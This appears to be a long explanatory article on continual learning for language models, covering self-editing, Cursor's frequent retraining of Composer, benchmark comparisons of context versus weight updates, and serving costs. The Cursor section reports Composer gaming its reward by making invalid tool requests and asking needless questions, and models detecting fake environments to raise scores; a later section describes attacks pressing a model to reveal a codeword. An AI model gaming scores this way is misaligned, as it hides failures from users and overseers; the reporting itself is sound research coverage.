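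The Rio Times reports that eight sessions produced three submitted edits and five withdrawals. The three edits gained 6.6, 4.0 and 0.5 percentage points, and the smallest gain could be chance. The paper's abstract says accuracy "only rises" over eight consecutive sessions, but this depends on withdrawing edits that don't help, and the gains don't add up from one session to the next. In another test, the researchers overwrote part of one layer with random noise, and the model repaired the damaged copy of itself, restoring it to over 80% of the original accuracy on image tasks.

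The three smaller models from the same family either made no edit or made edits that broke them, so self-editing may require a fairly capable model. A stronger model can also edit a weaker one. In the November blog post about GPT-6 Astra, the large model changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Such a large gain from so few changes suggests that the small model already had much of the ability but something was blocking it. Neither experiment shows that a model can add new knowledge this way, and The Rio Times had found no independent replication of the self-editing result by late November.

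### Retraining every five hours

At least one company has used its customers' behaviour to retrain a commercial model several times a day. Cursor makes a code editor with an AI assistant whose models include Cursor's own, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a process that can produce a new version of Composer as often as every five hours. Daily Dose of Data Science dates the account to March 2026.

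Cursor's editor records how people respond to what its model, Composer, does. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions, converts the responses into scores and uses reinforcement learning to adjust all of Composer's weights. It then tests the new version. If the results are good, the new version replaces the old one, and the process starts again.

Developers normally do this kind of training in simulated environments. According to the Cursor engineers, it is easy to simulate a computer but not the person using it. Federico Cassano, who led Cursor's research on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model sometimes detects that its environment is fake and tries tricks to raise its score.

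Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on real users. Edits that stayed in the users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and the model responded 10.3% faster. The gains are modest, and Cursor measured them itself without publishing margins of error. But the data come from people doing their own work, and most research on continual learning lacks such data.

The process also taught Composer some bad habits. At first, Cursor threw out examples in which the model had made an invalid request to a tool, such as one to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures. Later, Composer started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell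 until Cursor noticed the drop through its monitoring and changed the scoring.

Both failures show how hard it is to get a good training signal from ordinary use. Users hadn't asked for broken requests or needless questions, but the scoring rules rewarded them. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use, because people complain when their work doesn't get done. This is true of failures that users notice. If a model learned to write code that looks fine but breaks a month later, users might not complain in time.

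The short cycle also keeps the learning on-policy, because nearly all the training data comes from the version that Cursor is about to update, or one very close to it. Even so, the engineers say the signal is noisy and they need large batches of data. A single programming team couldn't supply billions of tokens every few hours, so this method depends on pooling data from many users.

However, it doesn't require owning the original model. Cursor built the later Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* gives its size as 1.04 trillion weights, with 32 billion active for each token.

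### Central retraining and learning in use

Cursor updates its Composer model using customers' reactions, but the copy a customer is working with doesn't learn anything. If a developer tells Composer on Monday morning that her team has banned a date library, her correction becomes a tiny part of the next update, along with the reactions of everyone else who used Composer that morning. On Tuesday, the model may be slightly better at handling dates in general, but it won't take the ban into account unless someone has saved a note about it.

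The methods also differ in who controls the lesson:

| Method | When the weights change | Who or what selects the lessons | Whose experience counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's retraining | With each new version, up to several times a day | Cursor, through its scoring rules and tests | All users together |
| Self-distillation on a firm's corrections | When the firm runs a training job | The firm | The firm's own staff |
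| A memory like the one in Titans | While the model reads | The update rule | Whoever supplied the text |

Only the last of these methods learns without a separate training job, and it has the least evidence of lasting benefit. The second could give each firm its own copy of the model. Cursor says it is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would be a step towards that.

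Other companies sell central retraining as a service. Datawizz (2026) announced a product that turns customers' edits and reopened support tickets into training data and tests each update before release. Its press release gives no results and describes "continuous" retraining as configurable rather than always on.

Frequent updates don't necessarily make a model better. *ContinualDrive* (2026) updated models that plan a car's route through traffic, using real driving logs of one type of situation at a time and training either all the weights or adapters. In simulations where the planner's decisions affected what happened next, none of the methods in the main tests measurably improved on the already deployed model. On a set of test scenarios more than ten times larger, every final version did worse than the deployed model. Training on all the situations together recovered much of the loss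 but still didn't beat the original.

A standard measure of forgetting didn't detect the problem. It compares a model's performance just after each lesson with its performance at the end of training, and the planners had already got worse by the first measurement.

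## Which learns better in direct tests, context or weights?

The experiments on notes and on weight updates mostly used different tasks and models, so they can't show which works better. In 2026, several research groups compared methods under the same conditions. In the broadest comparison of context and weights, records of past work helped agents more than weight updates did, but another group found the opposite on a different kind of task.

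### Scoring an agent while it learns

In ordinary benchmarks, a model starts each task afresh. To measure continual learning, researchers instead arrange related tasks in a sequence, such as 22 bugs in the same software project. The agent's first attempt at each bug counts towards its score, and only afterwards can it save a record of the attempt or update its weights before moving on to the next bug. The score therefore shows whether earlier bugs helped with new ones. Testing before learning goes back to work in statistics from the 1980s.

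A high score doesn't prove that the agent learned anything, since a capable model may do well from the start. Even a rising score can mislead if the later tasks happen to be easier. Researchers therefore also run the same model on the same tasks without any accumulated experience, and take the average difference:

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(r_t^{\text{with}} - r_t^{\text{without}}\right)$$

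Here N is the number of tasks and r is the reward on task t, with or without earlier experience. An easy task raises both rewards, so a high reward on it doesn't by itself count as learning.

*Continual Learning Bench* also divides the gain by the room for improvement, which is the highest possible average reward minus the average without experience. Suppose an agent averages 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1. The gain is 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, or 25%.

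### Fourteen ways to learn from 109 tasks

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, which researchers at Apple and the University of California, San Diego published in November 2026, uses this procedure to compare context and weights directly. The researchers tested Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion weights, in four environments. The model had to fix 22 bugs in the Python library xarray, do 21 file-management tasks through simulated apps, make 22 measurements in a text-based laboratory, and repair 44 faulty queries to a financial database. The researchers ran each set of tasks in five orders.

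To let the agent learn from context, the program gave it records of earlier attempts and their outcomes before each new task. The program could supply up to about 76,000 tokens of these records and didn't summarise or search them. The researchers tried four rules for choosing what to keep. To let the agent learn in its weights, they trained an adapter after each round of attempts, using either reinforcement learning or self-distillation. There were 14 methods in total, including those that combined learning from context with learning in weights.

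The table shows average success rates across the four environments for two of the four rules. Both rules stop adding records once the space is full.

| Records in context | Frozen weights | Reinforcement learning | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 37.0% | 27.1% |
| Successful attempts only | 49.4% | 51.6% | 48.2% |
| Best attempts, including failures | 43.5% | 49.8% | 44.5% |

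The best records alone added 20.6 percentage points, compared with 8.2 for reinforcement learning alone. Self-distillation alone did slightly worse than no learning, mainly because success in the simulated apps fell from 57.7% to 44.8%.

Adding reinforcement learning to the best records raised success by another 2.2 points, a small gain given that each average has a standard error of 1 point or more. The gain was 6.3 points with the rule in the last row of the table, and it appeared in every environment and task order. But it was only 1.1 points with a rule that also kept failures and dropped the oldest records when space ran out, so it isn't clear what determines the benefit. On two larger sets of tasks, each tested in one order, the combination of records and reinforcement learning came first.

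In the database environment, reinforcement learning alone (33.1%) did about as well as the best records alone (32.7%). That environment had twice as many tasks as the others, so weight updates might catch up with records over longer sequences, but one environment isn't enough to tell.

Reinforcement learning also benefited from repeated attempts at each task, which most jobs wouldn't allow. The agent made 16 separate attempts, which determined its score, then learned from them and made 16 more. This kind of reinforcement learning needs several attempts at the same task because it learns by comparing them. An agent that emails a customer can't send 32 versions to find out which works best. Repeated attempts also helped the records, since one success among the 16 was enough to provide an example for later tasks. Self-distillation got 48 attempts per task but only three training steps, compared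 with eight for reinforcement learning, so the two weight-update methods weren't tested under equal conditions.

### Faster work, fewer checks

Agents with records of past attempts worked faster. In the simulated apps, they almost stopped looking up documentation, presumably because the records already showed which commands to use. But they also skipped checks that each new task required. In the database environment, they increasingly submitted a repaired query without running any query first. On the last task of one sequence, agents with records did this in all 16 attempts, while the agent with neither records nor training ran a query every time. Every attempt at that task failed, and the checks wouldn't have helped, because the grader required the rows in an order that the task hadn't specified.

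They could have helped with a $119 electricity bill that the agent had to split equally among four people. In one attempt with records, the agent asked each of three roommates for $31.25 and submitted its work. After reinforcement learning, an agent with records worked out the correct share of $29.75 and read its payment requests back before submitting. All 16 of its attempts succeeded, compared with 10 of 16 for the agent that had only records.

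Across the four environments, adding reinforcement learning restored some of these checks but not the unnecessary lookups, probably because it rewards success on the current task and careless shortcuts sometimes fail. Self-distillation didn't have this effect consistently. Its teacher also relies on examples in its context, so it may pass on the same shortcuts. The researchers present this as a hypothesis and haven't shown that the extra checks caused the higher success rates. An instruction to test every query before submitting it might work as well, but none of the 14 methods included one.

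The researchers also tested some of the finished agents with parts removed. One that had learned from the xarray bugs through both an adapter and records solved 43.8% of them on a later run. It solved 32.1% with only the adapter and 23.6% with only the records. The weights had therefore stored something useful, although the agent may just have memorised these particular bugs. Records from the other three environments improved performance on the xarray bugs but made the agent worse at using the simulated apps.

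### Raw history and purpose-built memory

*Continual Learning Bench* (June 2026) tests much stronger models, but only with frozen weights. Its six kinds of task include software repair, poker and sales forecasting, and each contains a pattern that the agent can discover only through experience. In one task, the agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews. The column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. A correct answer scores higher if the agent used fewer exploratory queries. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

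The best system was also the simplest. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its whole history in the context window, achieved 25.4% of the possible gain. The researchers tried four kinds of memory with GPT-5.4:

| Memory for GPT-5.4 | Share of possible gain | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant | 20.2% | $18.30 |
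| ACE, which updates a playbook after each task | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad that the model edits itself | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Raw history can therefore beat memory systems that cost more, but it doesn't always. Mem0 matched raw history on gain but had a lower total reward, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained slightly more with a notepad than with its full history. The margins of error are also wide, at about 9 points either way for GPT-5.4 with its full history. Still, the overall pattern agrees with Zhang and colleagues' earlier finding that models did better with raw records than with lessons they had written and revised.

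The benchmark favours raw history because most of its sequences contain only tens of tasks. They are too short to properly test memory systems, which are most useful when the history no longer fits in the context window. Even so, the best system missed about three quarters of the possible gain. On one task, which combined five medical studies with different biases, no system learned much. The agents seem to have mistaken chance patterns in single studies for real ones.

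### Different kinds of change

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compares eight methods, mostly on Qwen3-8B. The methods include rewriting the model's instructions, fine-tuning, self-distillation, reinforcement learning and compressing text into trained memory. The researchers trained on a whole stage, typically 500 examples, and then tested the model on every stage, instead of scoring each task before the system learned from it. This showed what the model had forgotten and whether it had improved on stages it hadn't reached yet.

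The first sequence covered software tool use, then finance, then biology. GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best, improved the finance results by almost 40% but lost nearly all of that gain after the biology stage. Self-distillation was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. But an answer in the wrong format scored zero, so instructions rewritten for biology could lower finance scores even if the model could still solve the problems. The test also carried only one set of instructions forward, whereas a firm could keep the finance version and load it when needed.

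Another sequence used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, along with facts that stayed the same. Many of the supposed changes were only formatting edits. When the researchers removed these and gave credit for partly correct answers, self-distillation showed little damage to the unchanged facts. Its score on them had originally fallen from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, self-distillation didn't learn the new facts. Reinforcement learning raised the score on the last set of changed facts from 0.17 to about 0.22, a small improvement from a single run. None of the eight methods could look up the current article, which would be the obvious solution for most facts of this kind.

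The results were different again when the models predicted from a company's annual report whether its share price would rise over the next 30 days. The models trained on reports from 2015 to 2020 in chronological order. Self-distillation reached about 62% accuracy on later years, while reinforcement learning and rewritten instructions made predictions for those years worse. Share prices are noisy, so reinforcement learning can easily strengthen an answer that was right by luck. But each year's test had only 50 reports, so 62% accuracy on a single year could also be due to chance.

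In the most realistic test, agents carried out chains of actions in a copy of Gmail, with each step depending on the one before. A playbook of lessons raised a 32-billion-weight model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning on successful examples from a more capable model raised an 8-billion-weight model's success from zero to 40.0%, but on ten-step chains the fine-tuned model succeeded only 6.7% of the time. The results don't show which method is better, because the models and the sources of experience differed.

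### Where weight updates won

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest advantage for weight updates. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B several rules at once, such as never revealing a codeword and always writing formal English. A second model then had up to three messages to make Qwen3-8B break one of the rules, changing its approach after each failure. Without learning, Qwen3-8B kept to its rules in 27.2% of scenarios.

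The model learned from 100 such scenarios in five groups of 20. After each group, the researchers tested it on the groups it hadn't reached yet. On average, it resisted 28.3% of the new attacks with records of earlier attacks in its context, and 61.2% with self-distillation. At the end, they tested it on all 100 scenarios, and it resisted 24.1% with the records in context and 75.2% with self-distillation. Two forms of reinforcement learning were in between, at 43.9% and 49.0%.

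Fallah and colleagues think context is a poor fit for this task because the attacker needs to find only one weakness, while the defender has to follow every rule in a combination it may not have seen before. Their test also underused context. It limited the records to 20,000 tokens and included the attacks and feedback but not the model's own successful replies. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, the agent had nearly four times as much space and could reread whole attempts that had worked. Better-chosen examples might have narrowed the gap, but the gap was large.

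The kind of lesson probably matters too. An agent that fixes bugs in xarray benefits from knowing where things are and which commands work, and a single record can supply all of this. The rule-following model needed a habit of putting its standing rules ahead of the user's requests. It was given this instruction in its context as feedback after each failure, but it still put the user's requests first. Training may be more useful for instructions that a model has in its context but doesn't reliably follow.

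Self-distillation was the best method in this test and the worst in the 109-task comparison, so a method's name is a poor guide to how well it will work. The amount of training also differed. Fallah and colleagues let their system reuse each attempt for up to 50 training updates, and the gains depended heavily on this reuse. Their system needs only one attempt per scenario, so it is closer to real use than a method that needs 16.

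### Longer than any of the tests

Patel's standard for learning a job was six months of work, but the longest sequence in any of these tests was 120 hands of poker, played with frozen weights. The longest sequence with weight updates was the 100 attacks. Most tests also provided a reliable score soon after each attempt, which few jobs do.

Context would run out of space long before six months. When the xarray agent kept failed attempts as well as successes, its 76,000 tokens of context filled up after about four bugs. At that rate, a million-token window would hold records of 40 to 85 bugs, depending on the rule for dropping old records. After that, the system would have to summarise its records or choose among them, and repeated rewriting spoiled the notes in earlier experiments. Weight updates don't use up context, but the damage they do can build up with each lesson. Most of these tests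 stopped before either problem could become severe.

The model's size may also matter. All the weight updates in these comparisons used models with 8 or 9 billion weights, while the strongest models in *Continual Learning Bench* learned only from context. A more capable model might make better use of its records or learn more from each training step. The main results of the 109-task comparison also don't show whether the adapters damaged abilities that weren't needed in its four environments.

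## Does personalised learning cost less in a data centre than on the user's own hardware?

Data centres can answer questions at low cost mainly because thousands of users share one set of weights. Personalising a model with notes or small adapters keeps this advantage. A full personal copy of the model loses it, even in a data centre. Training the copy may cost less than running it afterwards.

### Why providers batch requests

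A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, takes about 2.7 milliseconds to read the weights of a model with 9 billion weights stored at one byte each, but less than 0.01 milliseconds to do the calculations for one token. With a single user, the chip's arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

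Providers use the spare time to process other people's requests. The chip reads each weight once and applies it to every request in the batch, so at first an extra request adds almost no time. Once the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, each further request slows the whole batch. In an interview with Patel, Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX, compared the batches to trains that leave about every 20 milliseconds, full or not, carrying any requests that have arrived by then.

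### The break-even batch for DeepSeek V3

Many large models use only some of their weights for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. In most layers, the model selects eight of 256 small networks, called experts, for each token, and one further expert is always active. Different tokens use different experts, so a large batch needs nearly all 671 billion weights.

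For such a batch, the times for reading and computing are roughly

$$t_{\text{read}} = \frac{N_{\text{total}}\, b}{M}, \qquad t_{\text{compute}} = \frac{2\,B\,N_{\text{active}}}{C}$$

Here N is the number of weights, b is the number of bytes per weight, M is how many bytes the memory delivers per second, B is the number of requests in the batch, and C is how many operations the chip performs per second. The 2 is there because each active weight needs one multiplication and one addition. The two times are equal when

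$$B = \frac{C\,b}{2M} \cdot \frac{N_{\text{total}}}{N_{\text{active}}}$$

According to NVIDIA, an H100 reads 3.35 trillion bytes and performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The computing speed doubles for models with a particular pattern of zeros, but DeepSeek V3 doesn't need to have that pattern. With one byte per weight, the first factor is 295. The second is 671/37, or about 18, so the break-even batch is about 5,400 requests. Adding chips doesn't change this, because it increases reading and computing speed by the same proportion.

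If a model uses all its weights for every token, the second factor is 1 and about 295 requests are enough. JAX's *How To Scale Your Model* gives a similar threshold of 240 for a Google chip.

Patel's figure for DeepSeek V3 is "more than 2,400". Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope* shows that this comes from rounding the first factor to 300 and multiplying by 8, which assumes that the model uses 32 of its 256 experts for each token. DeepSeek's report gives 8 of 256. That would make the second factor 32 for the experts alone, but it is 18 for the whole model because other parts are active for every token. Patel's figure is still correct as a lower bound, and Pope added that providers usually run batches two or three times the break-even size.

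DeepSeek's report on its own service fits the calculation. At the time, DeepSeek generated text on units of at least 320 chips, with one expert on each chip. An expert usually received no more than 256 tokens per step, fewer than the 295 needed to stop reading from memory being the bottleneck, and DeepSeek reported that it still was.

### What a lone user pays

Patel says that someone who runs personal weights alone might use computing power more than 100 times less efficiently. Pope put the possible penalty at a thousandfold, but his formula assumes that the chip reads every weight even for one request. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) notes that a single request needs only the 37 billion active weights, which is 37 gigabytes per token at one byte each. A batch of 5,400 requests shares the reading of all 671 gigabytes of weights, so each request accounts for about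 0.12 gigabytes. The ideal penalty is therefore about 300-fold, and Patel's figure is reasonable.

Real systems gain less from batching than the ideal. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens per second for each eight-chip server in a cluster of 96 H100s. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports 271 tokens per second when one server handles a single request. The first figure is about 82 times the second, but the comparison is rough because the model and chips were different. The single-user system also used speculative decoding, which drafts several tokens with little computation and has the large model check them together, so one reading of the weights can produce more than one token. *Faster MoE LLM Inference for Extremely Large Models* (2025) measured a smaller benefit from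 batching, with total output rising about 20-fold, from 479 to 9,453 tokens per second, as simultaneous requests grew from 2 to 768.

How much more a private machine costs per token depends on how busy it is. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) report in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that the full model can run on a server costing about $10,000 at nearly 20 tokens per second. If the server ran day and night for three years, its purchase price would come to about $5.30 per million tokens. The chip rental company Spheron listed an H100 at $2.65 an hour in November 2026. At that price and LMSYS's speed, a million output tokens cost about $0.26, not counting the chips that process the prompts. The private server is about 20 times as expensive per token, or nearly 90 times if it runs only 2,000 hours a year. Neither comparison includes the private server's electricity.

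### Notes, adapters and full copies

Personalisation affects these costs only to the extent that it stops users from sharing weights. Suppose 300 people use a model with 9 billion weights at the same time, with each weight stored in two bytes. The table shows how much weight data the chips have to read to generate one more token for each person.

| What the system keeps for each person | Weight data read in total | Per person |
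|---|---|---|
| Notes | 18 GB | 0.06 GB |
| An adapter 0.4% the size of the model | 40 GB | 0.13 GB |
| A full copy of the model | 5,400 GB | 18 GB |

Adapters double the reading in this example, but full copies increase it 300-fold.

Notes don't require separate weights, but each conversation still has its own stored activations. For DeepSeek V3, Zhao and colleagues put these at about 70 kilobytes per token, so 100,000 tokens of notes and history take up 7 gigabytes. If the model reads all of this for each new token, serving a lone user requires reading 44 gigabytes per token. In a large batch, this falls to about 7 gigabytes per user, so batching reduces the reading only sixfold. With 10,000 tokens of context, the reduction is about 45-fold.

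This affects the agents that did well in direct tests using raw histories, because some of them carried up to 76,000 tokens of records. A data centre gains less from serving users together when each user brings more history. Sparse attention weakens this effect by letting a model read only part of the stored activations for each token. DeepSeek has published one such design, though Pope said it was hard to know what the leading laboratories use.

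For adapters, the computation has to stay separate from the shared weights. Merging an adapter into the model makes it slightly faster for one person, but *CaraServe* (2024) explains that serving n people this way requires n copies of the whole model. The alternative is to compute

$$y = Wx + B(Ax)$$

for each request. W is the shared table of weights, which the chip reads once for everyone, while A and B are the two thin tables in one person's adapter.

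*S-LoRA* (2023) introduced a system that serves thousands of adapters from a single machine this way. Punica, another system from 2023, also processes requests for many adapters in one batch. *LoRA Land* (2024) described a public website that ran 25 specialised versions of the open-weight model Mistral-7B on a single chip. The website loaded each adapter when a request needed it and moved unused ones to cheaper memory.

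Newer systems are designed for cases where there are too many adapters or they differ too much. *Compress then Serve* (2024) compressed up to 1,024 adapters together and compared this with a standard system that kept at most 28 on the chip at once. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) found that adapters of different sizes slow each other down, and that a few are much more popular than the rest. Spreading them across machines by size and demand cut the number of chips needed by up to half. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes Predictive-LoRA, which tries to load an adapter before its user sends a request.

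Private learning is therefore fairly cheap for a provider, but only while the adapters are small. At the rate in the Cortex experiments, adding 10,000 facts would increase the model's size by about half. If each user's additions were half the size of the model in the example above, the chips would have to read 9 extra gigabytes per user, and most of the benefit of sharing the model would be lost.

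A full personal copy of a model has the same problem in a data centre as at home, because its owner's requests can't be batched with other people's. A copy of DeepSeek V3 would fill the memory of nine H100s and cost about $24 an hour to run at Spheron's price, spread over few requests unless the owner sent enough to form a batch. The provider could at least give the chips to someone else when the owner stopped working. Patel concludes that personal weights favour large organisations, which is true if the alternative is a shared model. But if people need full copies anyway, a data centre can't save money by batching their requests together, and owning a small machine becomes more competitive.

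### The cost of training

Training takes much more memory than answering questions. In a common setup, each weight needs 16 bytes: 2 for the weight itself, 2 for the correction that training computes for it, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages of earlier corrections, which the training program uses to choose the size of each step. A model with 9 billion weights therefore needs 144 gigabytes, plus room for activations. That is more than the combined graphics memory of two ordinary gaming PCs, and nearly fills two H100 data-centre GPUs.

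DeepSeek reduced this by storing each running average in 2 bytes. Together, the precise weights, corrections and averages still take 12 bytes per weight, or 108 gigabytes for the smaller model, not counting the working copy.

Adapters avoid most of this because training leaves the base model unchanged. The base model's weights can be stored at 4 bits, or half a byte, each, which takes 4.5 gigabytes. An adapter with 36 million weights, at 16 bytes each, adds about 0.6 gigabytes. Activations and other overheads can add several gigabytes, depending on the length of the training examples, but the whole job can still fit on a good consumer graphics card. Engineers call this combination of a 4-bit base model and a trained adapter QLoRA.

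Having only one user reduces efficiency less in training than in writing answers. Epoch AI explains that a model can process all the tokens of an input together, so the hardware can use the weights for many tokens each time it reads them, even with one user. Training also processes whole texts, so it has the same advantage.

The computing for a small update costs little. Training all the weights takes about six operations per weight for each token, so training the 9-billion-weight model on a million tokens of lessons takes 54 million billion operations. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed for 16-bit calculations would finish in a little over two minutes, at a rental cost of about $0.10. A laptop that sustained 10 trillion operations per second would need 90 minutes for the same work, and at 100 watts and $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $0.03. However, the laptop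 would probably have to train an adapter instead of all the weights, because its memory couldn't hold everything that full training requires.

Both figures are small enough that most professionals would ignore them. But one day's corrections might need far more than a million tokens, because training involves writing many versions of each lesson and replaying old ones. With 100 times as much data, the rented chips would finish in about four hours, for about $10. The laptop would need more than six days, so it couldn't learn each day's lessons overnight.

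Some learning methods suit idle machines better than this suggests. Reinforcement learning may need 16 attempts at the same task, and a private machine can generate them all in one batch. If the model uses all its weights for every token, the 16 attempts take little longer than one, as long as they fit in memory. A computer that sits idle at night could do this without slowing anyone down.

### Small personal models

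The machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel wants people to move from the large AI providers to local open-weight models. In *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step* (2025), he imagines a "Colin model" that knows his tastes and can reproduce his writing. It would learn from him through fine-tuning, whereas today's commercial assistants summarise past conversations.

His main reasons are economic and political. He worries that automation will move wages to AI companies, and that data centres concentrate both electrical and political power. A personal model might instead make its owner more valuable, because other people could use it only by working with that person. This would work only if the model were protected from theft and the worker owned it, and an employer who had paid for the training might claim ownership.

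The essay is dated June 2025 but discusses models from 2026, such as Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, which has 35 billion weights and uses about 3 billion per token. Raffel says this model scores about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a widely used index of model ability and runs at useful speeds on an M5 MacBook Pro. He also names Nvidia's Spark machines and AMD's Strix Halo as suitable hardware.

These machines are much slower at arithmetic than an H100, but a single user hardly notices because memory speed limits how fast the model generates text. Stored in 4 bits, Qwen3.6 takes up about 17.5 gigabytes, but generating each token requires reading only about 1.5 gigabytes. A laptop that reads 150 gigabytes per second could therefore produce at most 100 tokens per second. At half that speed and 100 watts, the electricity for a million tokens would cost about $0.11. A provider could serve the same model to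 many users at once for less, but someone who already owns the laptop would save very little by switching.

Sparse models suit lone users unusually well because the hardware reads few weights for each token. Zhao and colleagues make the same point, reporting that DeepSeek V2, with 236 billion weights, can reach nearly 20 tokens per second on a suitable PC, while a dense model of similar ability usually stays below 10.

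A model that answers questions cheaply may still learn poorly. Small models trained for a very long time may have the least room for new knowledge, as the experiments with Spanish and English suggested. The user would also lose some privacy by using a hosted model to write the training examples.

Raffel acknowledges other weaknesses. He estimates that open-weight models trail the best commercial ones by about six months, and choosing and running one is still difficult for most people. The best open-weight models come from companies with large budgets, many of them Chinese, that may stop releasing them as costs rise. Most of the infrastructure for personal fine-tuning has yet to be built. A start-up called Workshop Labs originally set out to do roughly this, but Thinking Machines bought it, and Raffel doesn't know whether the work continues.

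### Learning inside a 4-bit file

Local models are often stored at 4 bits per weight, and ordinary training produces a different file. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to teach such a model new facts so that the released file can still be recovered exactly.

A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, multiplied by a scale it shares with neighbouring weights. Suppose two adjacent values are 0.10 and 0.20. Any weight between 0.10 and 0.15 rounds to 0.10, so the file leaves that range unused. In-cell learning can move the weight from 0.10 to 0.13, but not to 0.16, which would round to 0.20. Rounding 0.13 gives 0.10 again, so anyone can recover the original model by rounding the weights.

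The method calculates each changed weight as

$$w_i = \hat{w}_i + M_i \tanh\big(s\,(BA)_i\big)$$

where ŵ is the stored value and M is the furthest the weight may safely move. BA is the product of two thin tables, as in an ordinary adapter, and s sets how strongly it acts. The function tanh always stays between -1 and 1, so training can't push the weight past its limit.

Published 4-bit versions of Qwen3 and Gemma learned 83–99% of a set of real facts with the method, and could also combine facts from separate sentences. After five further updates, a model retained 84.8% of its first lesson with replay and 19.3% without it.

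Each update leaves less room for later ones. For a model with 1.7 billion weights, Liu and colleagues estimate a total capacity of about 2.3 to 3.4 times what the first lesson used. Rounding the changed weights to a new 4-bit file makes room again, but lowers scores on general tests by 0.8 points on average.

They tried a full cycle of six lessons on a model with 8 billion weights, with replay throughout and a new file after every second lesson. In two runs, the model kept at least 92.8% of what it had first learned from each earlier lesson. But it lost plasticity, learning new lessons less and less well. Recall immediately after a lesson fell from 0.76 for the first to 0.38 for the last in one run, and from 0.82 to 0.45 in the other.

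The method also saves less memory than it may appear to. Rounding the changed weights to the original 4-bit values would erase what the model had learned, so the computer has to store the weights more precisely while the model runs or calculate the changes each time. The method is more useful for keeping track of versions. A hospital, for example, could add new knowledge to a model it had tested and later restore the tested version exactly. The updated model would still need its own tests.

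### A company's own servers

A company can share one private model among its employees instead of using a public service or running hundreds of separate copies. Patel expects a large company's staff and agents to generate enough simultaneous requests to run its own weights efficiently. For DeepSeek V3, this takes about 5,400 simultaneous requests, which would produce 270,000 tokens per second at one step every 20 milliseconds.

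Few companies need that much, but they don't have to reach break-even. A company with 540 simultaneous requests would pay about ten times the ideal cost per token, while a lone user would pay 300 times as much as the ideal. The company could also choose a model that uses all its weights for every token, for which 540 requests are more than enough. Medium-sized companies may therefore find sparse models less attractive than individuals or large providers do.

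A company that owns its servers also has to keep them busy. If its users are all in one time zone, it may have full batches in the morning and almost empty ones at night, whereas a cloud provider can serve another continent on the same chips. Overnight training could use some of that idle time. Pathways AI describes a possible schedule of this kind, in which models collect experience during the day and update their weights at night for each user, team or organisation.

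However, separate learning for each team would split the company's batch again. If 540 requests came evenly from ten departments, each with its own full copy of the model, only 54 requests would share each reading of a copy's weights. Adapters would avoid this because all ten departments could use the same base model and still keep what they learn separate. A branch office could do this without a data centre, since *EdgeLoRA* (2025) serves many adapters from one base model on small devices near their users.

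Companies that use several AI models have another reason to prefer notes to training. As Pathways AI points out, Claude and ChatGPT can read the same notes, but putting the lessons in both models' weights would mean paying for training twice.

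## Would commercial interests keep learning inside a few providers' services?

Data centres can serve personalised models cheaply, but customers would still have several data centres to choose from if they could take what a model had learned elsewhere. In his 2026 predictions, Dwarkesh Patel expects that choice to shrink because continual learning will give customers a strong reason, which they now lack, to stay with the leading laboratories.

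### Patel's predictions in order

Patel's argument begins with the feedback people give a model when they use it for difficult work. The provider turns this feedback into lessons that last beyond the session. The lessons improve the model, so it attracts more work, and that work supplies more lessons. Economists call this loop a data flywheel.

Patel also argues that continual learning would make it harder for customers to switch providers. A programmer today can start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Claude Code, and loses nothing by switching. But once a model has spent months learning how a firm works, replacing it would be like firing an experienced employee and training a new one from scratch. The provider could then charge much higher prices. Firms would anticipate this and resist, so he expects providers to subsidise customers who allow training on their sessions and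 perhaps to withhold the best models from those who refuse.

Patel acknowledges that he passes over the difference between updating one customer's weights and merging lessons from many customers. His predictions depend on it:

| Prediction | Kind of learning it needs |
|---|---|
| Use yields lessons | Either |
| The lessons improve the model for everyone | Pooled |
| The better model attracts more users | Pooled |
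| A model that knows a firm is costly to replace | A personal copy, or notes that the firm can't export |
| Providers reward customers who permit training, or shut out those who refuse | Pooled |

If learning works only in personal copies of a model, a provider's millions of users don't make the model better for a new customer, but existing customers may find it hard to leave because they would lose what their copies have learned. With only pooled learning, the best model keeps improving, but customers can leave without losing anything of their own.

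### What users teach a model

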